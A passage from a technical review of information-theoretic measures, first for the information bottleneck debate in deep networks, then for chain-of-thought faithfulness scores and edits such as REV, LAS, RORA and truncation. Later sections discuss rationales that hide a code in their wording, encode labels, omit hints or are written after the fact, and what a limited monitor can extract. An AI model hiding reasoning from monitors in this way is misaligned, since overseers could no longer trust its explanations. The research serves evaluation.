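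The plots showed two phases. Both quantities rose at first, as the network learned to fit the labels. Then I(X;T) fell during a much longer compression phase. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby concluded that the network was discarding input details irrelevant to the label, and that this explained why deep networks generalise, or do well on new data. They attributed the compression to stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, which adjusts the weights using small random batches of data. Once the errors are small, the adjustments are mostly random, and in their account this randomness erases unneeded detail.

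### Saturation and bins

Saxe, Bansal and colleagues reproduced the two phases with the original code in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (2018). They then replaced tanh with ReLU, the more common function max(0, x), which has no upper limit. I(X;T) rose in every ReLU layer and never fell. Larger networks trained to recognise handwritten digits showed the same contrast between tanh and ReLU.

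They used a model with a single hidden neuron to trace the effect to the bins. A version with four equally likely inputs (−2, −1, 1 and 2) can be worked out by hand. The neuron multiplies its input by a weight and applies tanh, and each of the 30 bins is about 0.067 wide.

| Weight | Activations for inputs 1 and 2 | Binned information | True information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.010 and 0.020 | 1 bit | 2 bits |
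| 0.5 | 0.46 and 0.76 | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| 5 | 0.99991 and 0.999999996 | 1 bit | 2 bits |

With a small weight, the activations for the two positive inputs fall into the same bin next to zero. With a medium weight they fall into separate bins, and with a large weight they both fall into the last bin. The activations for the negative inputs do the same on the other side of zero. Weights usually start small and grow during training, so the binned information rises and then falls, even though the four activations always differ from one another. With ReLU, large activations keep spreading out instead of piling up at a limit.

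Saxe and colleagues also found that compression did not track generalisation. Tanh networks trained on 30% of the data compressed and still overfitted, meaning they learned peculiarities of the training examples. Networks without a nonlinear function did not compress, and some generalised well while others overfitted badly. Compression did not require random sampling during training either, because tanh networks compressed just as much when each adjustment used the whole training set.

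One of their experiments does support part of the original intuition. They gave a network 30 inputs that mattered for the task and 70 that did not. The network's information about the irrelevant inputs fell during training, but this happened while it was fitting the labels, and its total information about the input did not fall.

The argument began during peer review, as Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen recount in *Information Bottleneck* (2021). Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby replied that their critics "don't know how to estimate mutual information correctly" and presented a ReLU network that showed both phases. Saxe and colleagues tried two more estimators, one of them based on nearest neighbours, and still found no compression in ReLU networks. Noshad and colleagues later found two phases in the ReLU counterexample using another new estimator. Chelombiev and colleagues got mixed results with bins that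 adapt to the activations, which makes a bad choice of bins less likely. Lorenzen and colleagues point out that adaptive bins still only give an estimate.

### Twelve bits at every layer

A better estimator could not have settled the argument, because in a tanh network the true value of I(X;T) does not change during training. This takes three steps to show for the 12-bit data:

1. Each of the 4,096 inputs has probability 1/4,096, so the entropy of the input is log₂ 4,096 = 12 bits.
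2. The input determines the activations, so H(T|X) = 0 and I(X;T) = H(T).
3. If no two inputs produce exactly the same activations, T has 4,096 equally likely values, so H(T) is also 12 bits.

The result is 12 bits whether the layer has ten neurons or two, both before and after training. I(T;Y) is always 1 bit, because the activations identify the input and the input determines the label. Information is lost only if different inputs produce identical activations. If each activation pattern were shared by exactly two inputs, for example, the result would be 11 bits.

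Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, explain that with strictly increasing activation functions such as tanh, different inputs stay distinct for almost every choice of weights. (ReLU can merge inputs because it sets all negative numbers to zero.) With tanh and continuous inputs, the true mutual information between the inputs and a hidden layer is infinite, because a real number can carry unlimited detail. The rises and falls in the plots for tanh networks must therefore come from the binning. When Goldfeld and colleagues made the bins smaller, the curves moved up towards 12 bits (8.3 nats) and flattened out.

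Coarse bins also cap the estimate at a value that depends on the layer's size. A layer of two neurons with 30 bins each has 900 possible combinations, so its estimate cannot exceed log₂ 900 ≈ 9.8 bits, whatever the network has learned.

Alomrani raises a related objection to the claim that compression explains generalisation. Some networks are invertible by design, so anyone can recover the input from any layer. These networks cannot compress the input, yet they match the best other networks on practical benchmarks.

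When activations bunch together, they occupy fewer bins and the binned estimate of mutual information falls. Goldfeld and colleagues showed that activations for inputs with the same label bunch together during training, and concluded that earlier studies had been measuring this clustering. Clustering is a real change in the network, but it depends on distances between activations, which don't affect mutual information.

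### Networks that lose information

I(X;T) can vary in a network that discards information as part of its normal operation. Goldfeld and colleagues built such networks by adding random noise to the output of every hidden neuron, during both training and use. On handwritten digits, a network with noise of standard deviation 0.05 made about 50 errors, as did the ordinary network, but one with noise of standard deviation 0.5 made 2,200.

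One of their examples has a single noisy tanh neuron and four inputs, −3, −1, 1 and 3. The first three inputs belong to one class and the last to another. As the weight grows, the four outputs first move apart and the information rises. The outputs for the first three inputs then crowd together near −1, where the noise makes them hard to tell apart, and the information falls. If those three outputs merged completely, the information would drop from 2 bits to 0.81 bits, the entropy of a choice with probabilities 3/4 and 1/4.

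Their noisy version of the original tanh network also compressed, so compression can be real. But the compression disappeared when they constrained the weights to prevent saturation, and the constrained network was slightly more accurate on test data (98% versus 97%). A noisy network without nonlinear functions also compressed, so saturation is not the only possible cause.

Lorenzen and colleagues instead used quantised networks, which round every activation to one of 256 values. The rounding resembles binning, but the network computes with the rounded values, so it also loses any information lost in rounding. With only 4,096 possible inputs, the researchers could calculate the information exactly. The output layer compressed in every experiment. Among the hidden layers, only the last compressed in tanh networks, and none did in ReLU networks. These results support the criticism by Saxe and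 colleagues, but they also show that compression in tanh networks is not always caused by the measurement.

Lorenzen and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits and saw small compression phases in a ReLU network that narrowed to two neurons. The narrow layer limited the network's accuracy to about 90%. Wider networks were over 95% accurate, but the information in their hidden layers stayed at its maximum, so there was no compression to analyse.

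### The state of the dispute

Nothnagel and Geiger (2026), in *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, question even the exact values. A layer of eight neurons with 256 values each has 2⁶⁴ possible states, and they calculate that a reliable estimate would need about 10³⁵ samples. This criticism applies when the data are a sample from a larger population, as images of digits are, but not to the 12-bit inputs, because the 4,096 strings are the whole population.

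Nothnagel and Geiger trained 375 networks whose binary neurons output only 0 or 1. They limited most of their analysis to layers of about ten neurons for 10,000 samples, because with too few samples the entropy of a larger layer is underestimated. In a simulation with 1,000 samples of 20 independent fair bits, the true entropy is 20 bits, but the estimate levels off near log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, because almost every sample is unique. An estimate close to the logarithm of the sample size is therefore a sign that there are too few samples.

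Compression was common, with I(X;T) ending at least 25% below its maximum in most experiments. In one network trained on digits, I(X;T) ended just above log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits, which suggests that the layer had come to produce roughly one pattern for each digit.

The rank correlation between a layer's final information about the input, I(X;T), and accuracy ranged from −0.76, where compressed layers went with better accuracy, to +0.86, where they went with worse accuracy. The sign differed even between architectures trained on the same images. Nothnagel and Geiger suggest that a layer can have little information about the input either because it has dropped irrelevant detail or because it has failed to learn the task, and I(X;T) alone cannot distinguish these cases.

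They also found that information in binary networks was often highest at the start of training, whereas binned estimates for ordinary networks usually rise at first. Small initial weights put ordinary activations into a few central bins, as in the first row of the table for tanh. Binning may therefore cause the early rise in I(X;T) as much as it causes the later fall.

The choice of estimator still matters for larger networks. In *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025), binning gave an interpretable pattern for image networks called ResNets, but a kernel density estimator, which places a small probability distribution around each activation, did not. Other papers keep the bottleneck picture while acknowledging the doubts. *Learning is Forgetting* (2026), for example, describes language model training as lossy compression.

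In *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026) train a simple decoder to reconstruct a layer's input from its output and report how much of the variance it recovers, which avoids estimating mutual information. They compare each trained layer with a random layer of the same shape to separate the effect of training from that of the architecture. In nine image networks, recovery generally fell with depth, but it depended more consistently on how strongly each layer reduced the effective number of dimensions. The difference between trained and random layers varied by architecture. A fall in recovery from layer to layer is therefore weak evidence that the network has learned to discard information.

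### Hidden states during reasoning

The 12-bit argument also applies to language models. An ordinary language model computes its hidden states T from the prompt and the tokens written so far, so I(T;A|X,Z) = 0.

If the hidden state at each step of a chain of thought is different for every different text so far, it carries exactly the same information about the answer as that text. Each longer text includes the shorter one, so this information can never fall from one step to the next. Suppose a model commits to option B or C at its fiftieth token, with equal probability, and always gives that option as its answer. If nothing earlier predicts the choice, the true information is zero before that token and one bit from then on. A curve that jumps at the fiftieth token and drops back at the next therefore can't be a curve of mutual information.

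Such a jump could still reflect a real change, since the answer may be easier to read from the state at some steps than at others, just as clustering was a real change in the small networks. It could also come from the scale of the activations or the estimator's settings. Even a real change would not show whether the model uses what the state contains, which an evaluator can test only by altering the state or the text.

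### Information peaks at thinking tokens

Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Reasoning Dynamics with Mutual Information*, studied open-weight reasoning models as they worked on competition mathematics. At every token, they measured the mutual information between the model's last-layer hidden state and the state it produced when it read the correct answer. The values were mostly low, with sudden peaks at 0.5% to 5% of the tokens. The peaks often fell on words such as "So", "Hmm" and "Wait", which the researchers call thinking tokens.

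Although they describe the curves as mutual information, they calculated a different measure, the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). It takes n pairs of states and answers and checks whether pairs with similar states also have similar answers. The calculation has three steps:

1. Compute the similarity of every two states as exp(−distance²/2σ²), which is 1 for identical states and close to 0 for distant ones. Put these values in a table K, and make a second table L for the answers in the same way.
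2. Adjust each table by subtracting averages, so that every row and column adds up to zero.
3. Multiply the matching entries of the two adjusted tables, add up the products and divide by (n − 1)².

HSIC is zero for independent variables, apart from sampling error, so it can be used to test for dependence. But it is not measured in bits, and it depends on the width σ, which sets how close two states must be to count as similar. Qian and colleagues searched for a suitable width between 50 and 400.

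HSIC can also fall when mutual information rises. Suppose the states form m equally common groups, each group goes with its own answer, and similarity is 1 within a group and 0 between groups. For large samples, HSIC is then 1/m − 1/m², while the mutual information is log₂ m:

| Groups | Mutual information | HSIC |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 bit | 0.25 |
| 4 | 2 bits | 0.19 |
| 100 | 6.6 bits | 0.01 |

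With this measure of similarity, the formula that Qian and colleagues give cannot exceed 1, but they report averages as high as 4.04, so they must have used some other scaling or formula. The averages also differ enormously between models, with 2.20 for a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model and 0.04 for a 70-billion-parameter general model. The smaller model's states are unlikely to have been 55 times as informative about the correct answers. A difference in the scale of the activations is a more likely explanation.

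It is also unclear what the n pairs are in a curve for a single problem, since one token of one solution gives only one state and one answer. If the calculation treats the coordinates of the two vectors as separate samples, it measures how much the vectors resemble each other, not whether states and answers vary together across problems.

Qian and colleagues support their interpretation with two theorems that bound the probability of error using the information that all the states together carry about the correct answer Y. By the chain rule, each state contributes to this total only what it adds to the earlier ones. A state whose separate score peaks may therefore contribute nothing, because the earlier states may already contain the same information.

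The total also has the 12-bit problem. If every problem produces a different state at the first token, that state identifies the problem and therefore its correct answer. All the information is then present before any reasoning, and the upper bound on the error is zero. The bound holds for an ideal reader who knows which answer belongs to each state, but not for the model, which may still get the problem wrong.

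Their experiments provide better evidence than the curves. When they prevented models from writing thinking tokens, accuracy on mathematics problems fell substantially, while blocking the same number of other tokens, chosen at random, had little effect. Because this is an intervention, it shows that the models' performance depended on writing those words, but it does not show that the peaks explain why. "So" and "Let" are very common, and blocking common words may disrupt a model more than blocking rare ones, whatever their hidden states contain. A stricter comparison would block words that are equally common but do not occur at peaks.

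The shuffling check described earlier would help here too. If "Wait" still produced a peak when paired with the correct answers to other problems, the peak would reflect something about the word's hidden state in general. A test of faithfulness would also need to use the model's own answer A instead of the correct one, because a rationale that leads a model to a wrong answer can still be faithful.

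### A bottleneck for rationales

The bottleneck objective can also apply to the rationale itself, as a goal for training. One would look for rationales Z that minimise

I(X;Z) − β I(Z;Y).

This version does not depend on bins or the scale of activations, because two texts are either identical or different. However, I(X;Z) is still hard to estimate for long texts. The idea has some appeal because a good rationale should leave out details of the question that do not affect the answer.

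But in the table for the 12-bit example, the best summary with β above 1 was the label alone. By the same objective, the best rationale states the correct answer and gives no reasons. Suppose a question asks for the cost of 12 tickets at 7 dollars each. A rationale that contains "12 × 7 = 84" reveals more about the question than one that contains only "84", and both reveal the answer completely. The objective therefore penalises showing the working. Replacing Y with the model's own answer A does not help, because "84" reveals that answer just as completely.

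## How much a given reader can extract from a rationale

The prompt in the ticket question already determines the correct answer, so a rationale containing "12 × 7 = 84" adds no mutual information about that answer, although it would help a reader who cannot multiply. Mutual information does not depend on how much computation a reader needs to work something out. An encrypted text therefore carries as much of it as the plain text, provided that a reader with unlimited computing power could decrypt it.

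Several scores for rationales instead measure how much a limited reader can extract from them. Most date from 2020 to 2024, and researchers developed them mainly to compare written explanations in question-answering datasets.

### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define usable information, or V-information, relative to a class V of readers. A reader is any rule f that takes in a text and gives a probability for each answer. The class might contain all linear classifiers, for example, or all neural networks of a certain design. Two entropies describe how well the best reader in the class can predict the answer:

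H_V(A) = lowest average of −log₂ f(a) without the rationale

H_V(A|Z) = lowest average of −log₂ f(a|z) with the rationale.

Usable information is the difference:

I_V(Z→A) = H_V(A) − H_V(A|Z).

If the class of readers V contains every possible reader, usable information equals the mutual information I(Z;A). Xu and colleagues require V to satisfy optional ignorance, which means that for every prediction a reader in V could make, V also contains a reader that makes the same prediction whatever text it gets. Since ignoring the rationale is always an option, usable information is never negative.

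Suppose each rationale contains two independent statements, each equally likely to be true or false, and the answer is "yes" exactly when one is true and the other false. The mutual information between rationale and answer is 1 bit. If the readers in V can take in only one of the statements, the usable information is zero, because knowing whether one statement is true doesn't help predict the answer. If a program replaces the two statements with "same" or "different", depending on whether their truth values match, the mutual information is still 1 bit, but the usable information rises to 1 bit.

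The data-processing inequality rules out such an increase for mutual information. Xu and colleagues therefore say that usable information violates the inequality, with decryption as an example. *Data Checklist* (2024) counters that there is no violation, because processing only makes existing information easier to use. Both papers accept that usable information can rise, so the disagreement is about wording.

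Usable information is also asymmetric. It can be easy to predict A from Z but hard to predict Z from A, as with functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. The easier direction of prediction need not match the direction of cause, as the afterthought model shows.

Restricting the readers makes estimation easier. If their log-probabilities always lie between −B and B, Xu and colleagues prove that an estimate from n samples is off by at most

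4R + 2B √(2 ln(1/δ)/n)

with probability at least 1 − 2δ. R measures how flexible the readers are, and it typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. With B = 10 nats, 10,000 samples and 95% confidence, the second term is about 0.54 nats. This does not contradict the limit that McAllester and Stratos proved, because the guarantee covers only what readers in V can extract, and there may be much more information in the text.

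To take account of the prompt, one can use conditional usable information:

I_V(Z→A|X) = H_V(A|X) − H_V(A|X,Z).

In the ticket question with four options, a reader who cannot multiply might consider all four equally likely until the rationale narrows them to one, so the rationale provides 2 bits. It provides zero bits to a reader who can multiply, because that reader can work out the answer without it. A stronger reader can therefore give a rationale a lower score, and scores are comparable only if the reader is the same.

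*A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) extends the definition from log-probabilities to any measure of success. If a rationale raises a reader's accuracy from 60% to 75%, its usable information for that reader is 15 percentage points. A text can have more usable information for its writer than for an outside reader.

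### REV

Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, applied conditional usable information to free-text rationales. They wanted to measure what a rationale adds beyond restating the question and its answer. The procedure has four steps:

1. Combine the question and the label into a plain statement b, called the vacuous rationale. For a question about where to keep mushrooms fresh, with the label "refrigerator", it is "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator."
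2. Train one reader, g′, to predict the label from b alone.
3. Train a second reader, g, to predict the label from b and the rationale z together.
4. Score each rationale as ln g(label|z,b) − ln g′(label|b), and average over the test set.

If the first reader gives the label probability 0.5 and the second gives it 0.9, the score is ln(0.9/0.5) = 0.59. A score of zero means the rationale added nothing to the vacuous statement, and a negative score means it lowered the label's probability.

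Both readers were versions of T5, a language model from 2019, which Chen and colleagues trained on human-written rationales for correct labels. They then scored rationales from four sources on four datasets. ECQA and CoS-E contain common-sense questions, QuaRTz concerns relationships between quantities, and e-SNLI asks whether one sentence follows from another. Besides the human rationales, there were three kinds from T5 models, which differed in when the model got or chose the label:

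| Dataset | Human | Model given the correct label | Model chose label first | Model wrote rationale first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECQA | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| CoS-E | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| QuaRTz | 1.39 | 1.37 | 1.34 | 1.02 |
| e-SNLI | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

Scores on e-SNLI are low because most of its rationales follow a template such as "A implies B" and give no reasons.

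For 230 ECQA questions, crowdworkers judged whether each rationale justified its label and, if so, how much information it added. Their ranking of the four sources matched the REV ranking. Two older scores based on accuracy put the last two sources in the opposite order.

This agreement is good evidence that REV measures something people value in an explanation, but not evidence of faithfulness. Only the rationales in the last column could have influenced the model's choice of label, and they came last in both rankings. Chen and colleagues had expected these rationales to fit their labels less well, because the model had to choose from a fixed list of options after writing freely.

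The REV paper also scored chains of thought from GPT-3 and LaMDA. Rationales for right and wrong answers had similar scores, so REV does not measure correctness. LaMDA had a higher average score than GPT-3 (0.99 versus 0.92), even though it was right less often (59% versus 77%).

### Rationales that give away the label

The simplest way for a rationale to make a label predictable is to state it, a problem called leakage. For a true-or-false question that the reader cannot answer, the rationale "The answer is True" raises the probability of that label from about 0.5 to almost 1. The gain is about ln 2 = 0.69 nats, which is the most that any rationale, including a careful argument, could achieve.

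Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, had already proposed a correction. They trained a simulator, another T5 model, to predict the output of the model under test, whether or not that output was correct. For each example, the simulator makes three predictions: from the prompt and rationale together, from the prompt alone, and from the rationale alone. If it is right from the rationale alone, the example counts as leaking. The score, called LAS, is calculated as follows:

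LAS = ½ (gain in accuracy among leaking examples + gain in accuracy among the others),

where the gain is the simulator's accuracy with the prompt and rationale minus its accuracy with the prompt alone. Suppose 900 of 1,000 rationales leak and raise accuracy by 20 points, while the other 100 lower it by 10 points. The plain average is a gain of 17 points, but LAS is only 5.

Leakage was the normal case even for people. By the simulator's estimate, about 85% of human explanations in CoS-E and 97% in e-SNLI gave away the label. The correction also changed the ranking of models. These are the results for the common-sense questions:

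| Rationales | Simulator's accuracy | LAS |
|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 90.1% | 14.7 |
| One for each option, read by the answering model | 88.5% | 10.3 |
| Written from the question, read by the answering model | 82.2% | 3.8 |
| Written to fit the answer, not read by the answering model | 92.3% | −1.3 |
| Written from the question, not read by the answering model | 81.1% | −7.1 |

Models that read rationales before answering had higher LAS than those that did not, which gives some support for using the score as a sign of faithfulness. But human explanations had the highest LAS here, and four models are too few to establish a link. On e-SNLI, among models that wrote rationales to fit an answer, the difference between those that read rationales before answering and those that did not was within the margin of error.

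Hase and colleagues also asked crowdworkers to rate the explanations, but the ratings did not track LAS well. The best predictor of a high rating was whether the rationale alone gave away the answer, so human ratings are not a reliable check on a score meant to correct for leakage.

In *RORA*, Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) pointed out further problems with both methods. LAS is undefined when every rationale leaks, because one of its two groups is then empty. REV fails when the vacuous statement already makes the label obvious, since the rationale then has no uncertainty left to remove. Repeating the question word for word also scored 0.436 on REV, higher than any type of rationale in their two main comparisons. REV's readers see the vacuous statement but not the original question, so the repeated question probably lets them compare the two and see which words are the answer.

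Their own method trains a reader to ignore the leak:

1. Train a small model to predict the label from the rationale alone, and use gradients to find the words it relies on most. Jiang and colleagues assume that a small model will rely on giveaways because it cannot follow the reasoning.
2. Blank out those words and have another model fill the gaps in several ways, each to suit a different label. The correct label of the example stays the same, so the refilled words no longer predict it.
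3. Train a reader on all these versions, with a penalty that pushes it to predict equally well on each. It then has to rely on the rest of the rationale.
4. Subtract the log-probability of the label under a reader that sees only the question.

Leaving the blanks unfilled would not work. The grammar around a gap can reveal, for instance, that the missing word was "not".

Jiang and colleagues tested the method on StrategyQA, a set of true-or-false questions whose answers require several facts. Scores in different columns are on different scales:

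| Rationale | No correction | REV | LAS | RORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant facts | 0.121 | −0.038 | 0.024 | 0.115 |
| Facts plus the stated label | 0.673 | 0.145 | Undefined | 0.119 |
| Question and label restated | 0.505 | −0.005 | 0.131 | 0.043 |
| Stated label alone | 0.673 | 0.147 | Undefined | 0.038 |

Without a correction, stating the label provided almost the full 0.69 nats. With RORA, adding the label to the facts barely changed the score. On ECQA, where the options differ from question to question, REV also ranked the facts above the leaks.

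RORA also agreed more closely with human judgement. Across rationales from four language models, its scores had a modest correlation of 0.36 with crowdworkers' ratings of individual rationales, compared with 0.05 for REV. All four models had been given the answer and asked to explain it, so none of these rationales led to a decision.

Corrections for leakage can also conflict with faithfulness. Sufficiency requires the rationale to determine the answer, but LAS counts any rationale that does so as leaking, whether it gives a complete argument or only states the label. In the computer question from the first section, an honest rationale would have said that the metadata marked "open" as the answer. LAS would probably classify that rationale as leaking, and RORA might train its reader to ignore the words that disclosed the hint.

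### Explanations that encode the label

A rationale can reveal the label without stating it. In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) found an extreme case in systems that explain a decision by selecting parts of the input. One network, the selector, chooses which parts to show, and a second predicts the label from them. Popular methods trained the two together.

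On images of handwritten digits, one such method reached 96.0% accuracy while showing the second network a single pixel. The brightness of one pixel provides almost no information about which digit an image contains. The selector had classified the digit and encoded the result in the position of the pixel it chose.

To detect this, Jethani and colleagues trained an independent reader, EVAL-X, on images with pixels hidden at random, so it could not learn the selector's patterns. Its accuracy on the single pixels was 11.4%, close to the 10% expected from guessing. When they trained the second network on random selections too, that network reached 93.8% accuracy, and EVAL-X reached 86.7% on the same selections. Two radiologists who compared four methods on chest X-rays strongly preferred the selections from this approach.

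Joint training caused another problem, similar to omitting a hint. Jethani and colleagues describe a patient with chest pain, for whom a blood test determines whether a heart scan or a chest X-ray is more informative. A selector can show the appropriate scan and leave out the blood test, because the choice of scan already reveals the blood test's result.

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, define encoding generally, in terms of conditional dependence. An explanation encodes the label if the choice of which inputs to show helps predict the label even after the values of those inputs are known. They report that explanations generated by a large language model also encode in this sense. Cherry-picking has a similar effect in free text. If a model quotes only favourable reviews whenever it recommends a restaurant, the quotes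 reveal its recommendation even if it never used them to decide.

A reader's training data matters as much as its size. The LAS simulator learns from the tested model's own rationales and outputs, so it can learn patterns that an outsider would not recognise. REV's readers are less exposed to this because they learn from human rationales. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes the EVAL-X check for text and treats a 10% drop in accuracy under the independent reader as a warning sign. Retraining a reader on the explanations does not solve the problem, because the new reader can learn any code the explanations contain. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) shows that, in one such test, explanations with less information about the model can score better.

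### Borrowed rationales

REV and RORA each compute a score from a question, a rationale, a label and a set of trained readers. Neither calculation uses information about how the label was produced. If two models give the same answer to every question and someone replaces the first model's rationales with the second's, the first model gets the second's score, even though it never processed those rationales. In the REV experiments, human explanations scored highest on three of the four datasets, although no model had used them to choose its label.

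LAS is tied somewhat more closely to the model, because its simulator predicts the model's own output. A rationale borrowed from another model would lower the score if it supported a different answer. But if the two models always agree and the simulator stays the same, swapping their rationales still gives the first model the second's score. The entropy under a separate reader, which Jia and colleagues use to measure sufficiency, has the same limitation.

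These scores are more useful for judging whether a particular reader can learn from a text. A monitor is a limited reader, so usable information measures what it can learn from a text better than mutual information does.

### The gain from each step

Ton, Taufiq and Liu (2024), in *Understanding Chain-of-Thought in LLMs through Information Theory*, applied a similar idea to individual steps. They trained a separate supervisor model g to predict the correct answer Y from the question and the reasoning up to any point. The information gain of step j is the average of

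ln g(Y|steps up to j) − ln g(Y|steps up to j−1).

A correct step should make the right answer more predictable. Researchers can therefore locate errors by finding steps that don't, without paying people to label every step.

In one experiment, Llama-3-8B received two random numbers x and y below 100,000 and calculated 3x, then 2y, then their sum. It got the three steps right 80%, 98% and 42% of the time, and the gains were 0.67, 0.24 and 0.03. An alternative method, which predicts whether the final answer will be correct, gave 0.24 at every step. The model's errors depended mostly on the sizes of x and y, so this method could predict failure from the prompt without finding the step that caused it.

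The method also worked on solutions to harder mathematics problems, though less clearly. Steps that human annotators marked correct had an average gain of 0.17, compared with 0.06 for incorrect ones. On an equal mix of the two, the method classified 74% of individual steps correctly.

The target in all these experiments is the correct answer, not the model's own. In the addition task, the third step contains the model's final answer, but its gain is close to zero because the sum is often wrong. To measure faithfulness, an evaluator would have to train the supervisor to predict the model's answer, A, instead of the correct answer, Y.

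The gain that Ton and colleagues call conditional mutual information is better described as usable information. The numbers x and y determine the correct sum, so every step has a gain of zero for an ideal reader. The gains are positive because the supervisor cannot easily compute the sum without the steps. A better supervisor might need none of them, and the gains would shrink even though the model's reasoning had not changed.

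Later work has relied more on the tested model's own probabilities, as the resampling score does. *Think or Not?* (2025) measures how much entropy falls from step to step, like the conditional-entropy score described earlier, but computes the entropy over the answer options instead of the tokens of the correct answer. This version needs neither a separate supervisor nor the correct answer. A second version tracks the model's confidence in the correct option.

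The first version comes closer to measuring what moves the model's decision, but it misses reversals. If a step shifts the probabilities of options B and C from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.1 and 0.9, the entropy stays the same, so the gain is zero. The KL divergence between the two distributions is about 2.5 bits, so an evaluator who wants to detect such reversals should compare the distributions themselves.

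## Editing the rationale and watching the answer

The scores in the previous section take each rationale as the model wrote it, so they cannot separate the relay, where the answer copies the rationale, from the bypass, where both copy the prompt. To do that, an evaluator has to change something and run the model again. The usual method is to edit the rationale, but researchers have also added hints to the prompt and altered the model's activations. Each procedure probes a different quantity:

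| Procedure | What changes | What it probes |
|---|---|---|
| Early cutting | The rationale ends after k sentences | H(A\|X, first k sentences) |
| Inserted mistake | One sentence becomes false | KL divergence between the answers after do(z) and do(z′) |
| Paraphrase | The wording changes and the meaning stays | I(wording;A\|X, meaning) |
| Filler | Dots take the place of the text | Effect of extra computation when I(Z;A) is zero |
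| Hint | The prompt gains a cue | Completeness, I(X;A\|Z) |
| Injected thought | The rationale gains a thought | Information flow from that thought to A |
| Probe and steering | Activations before the rationale | Usable information about A, and whether it affects A |

Most studies count changed answers instead of computing these quantities. Counting is simpler but less sensitive, because an edit can halve an answer's probability and still leave it the most likely.

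### Four edits from 2023

In 2023, Lanham, Chen and colleagues, in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested an assistant model with 175 billion parameters on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The model wrote 100 rationales for each question, with an average length of four sentences. The researchers then changed the rationales in four ways:

1. They cut the text after each sentence in turn and asked for the answer straight away.
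2. They had another model rewrite one sentence so that it contained a mistake, and let the tested model continue from there.
3. They had a model that could not see the question reword the beginning, and again let the tested model continue.
4. They replaced the whole rationale with dots.

The table shows the approximate share of answers that changed, averaged over the places where the researchers made the cut or inserted the mistake:

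| Questions | Changed by cutting | Changed by a mistake | Accuracy without rationale | Accuracy with rationale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 44% | 52% | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 26% | 31% | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 12% | 21% | 68% | 71% |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 12% | 23% | 71% | 66% |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 11% | 20% | 59% | 63% |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 7% | 15% | 82% | 84% |
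| ARC Challenge (science) | 5% | 11% | 88% | 90% |
| ARC Easy (science) | 2% | 7% | 96% | 96% |

The LogiQA results show that a rationale can affect answers without improving them much. Adding the rationale raised accuracy by only one point, but cutting it short changed about a quarter of the answers.

Lanham and colleagues recorded the model's probability for every option, so their method can also track how the answer's entropy falls through the rationale. If the answer depends on the rationale, entropy should stay high until the decisive sentence.

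However, the curve describes an interrupted model. In the ticket question, suppose that a model always reaches 84 if it can write out the multiplication, but guesses among four options if it is stopped first. The answer it would eventually give has zero entropy throughout, because that answer is certain from the start. The interrupted answer has 2 bits of entropy before the multiplication and none after it. Cutting the rationale early therefore detects that the model needs the text, as removing the whole rationale does.

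Inserted mistakes changed more answers than cuts did on every set. One likely reason is that a cut only removes support for an answer, while a mistake supports a different one. In one AQuA problem, 30% of people own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so 7.2% of everyone owns at least four. When the researchers changed 24% to 20%, the model calculated 6%, found no such option and picked 4.67%. The researchers judged at least 80% of the inserted mistakes plausible, so up to a fifth of the edits may have tested very little.

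Paraphrasing separates meaning from wording. If we write M for the meaning of a rationale and W for its wording, the chain rule gives

I(Z;A|X) = I(M;A|X) + I(W;A|X,M).

A paraphrase keeps the meaning M and replaces the wording W, so it should change the answers only if the second term is above zero. That would be the case if the model reasoned in a code based on word choice. Accuracy after paraphrasing closely matched the original accuracy on almost all sets, which is good evidence against a code that improves accuracy. It is weaker evidence against codes in general, because the tested model wrote the rest of the rationale itself and could have used the code again there.

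Filler text tests whether rationales help through their content or through the extra computation they allow. A row of dots contains no reasoning, but the model still processes every dot and could in principle use that processing to work on the problem. No amount of filler raised accuracy, and on some sets accuracy fell slightly. The benefit of the rationales therefore came from their content, at least in this model, which was not trained to use filler.

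### Larger models and easier questions

Lanham and colleagues also compared models of different sizes by checking how often removing the whole rationale changed the answer. On seven of the eight sets, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer more often than one with 175 billion. On addition problems, where the researchers could control the difficulty, removing the rationale changed the answer less often for larger models and for easier sums.

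This is probably because a larger model can answer more questions directly from the prompt. The result therefore depends on how hard the questions are for the model, not on its size as such. A current model can probably answer most of these 2023 questions without reasoning, so an evaluator who reuses them would learn little about how that model handles hard problems.

### Removing a rationale and supplying a wrong one

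Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, compared two edits to the reasoning of five small instruction-tuned models on four yes-or-no tasks. They took 50 correct answers for each combination of model and task. Replacing the reasoning with an ellipsis changed at most 20% of answers in 18 of the 20 combinations. Supplying reasoning that implied the opposite answer changed more. On one task, spotting anachronisms in statements about history, this second edit changed more than half of the answers for every model, although reasoning helped accuracy less there than on any other task.

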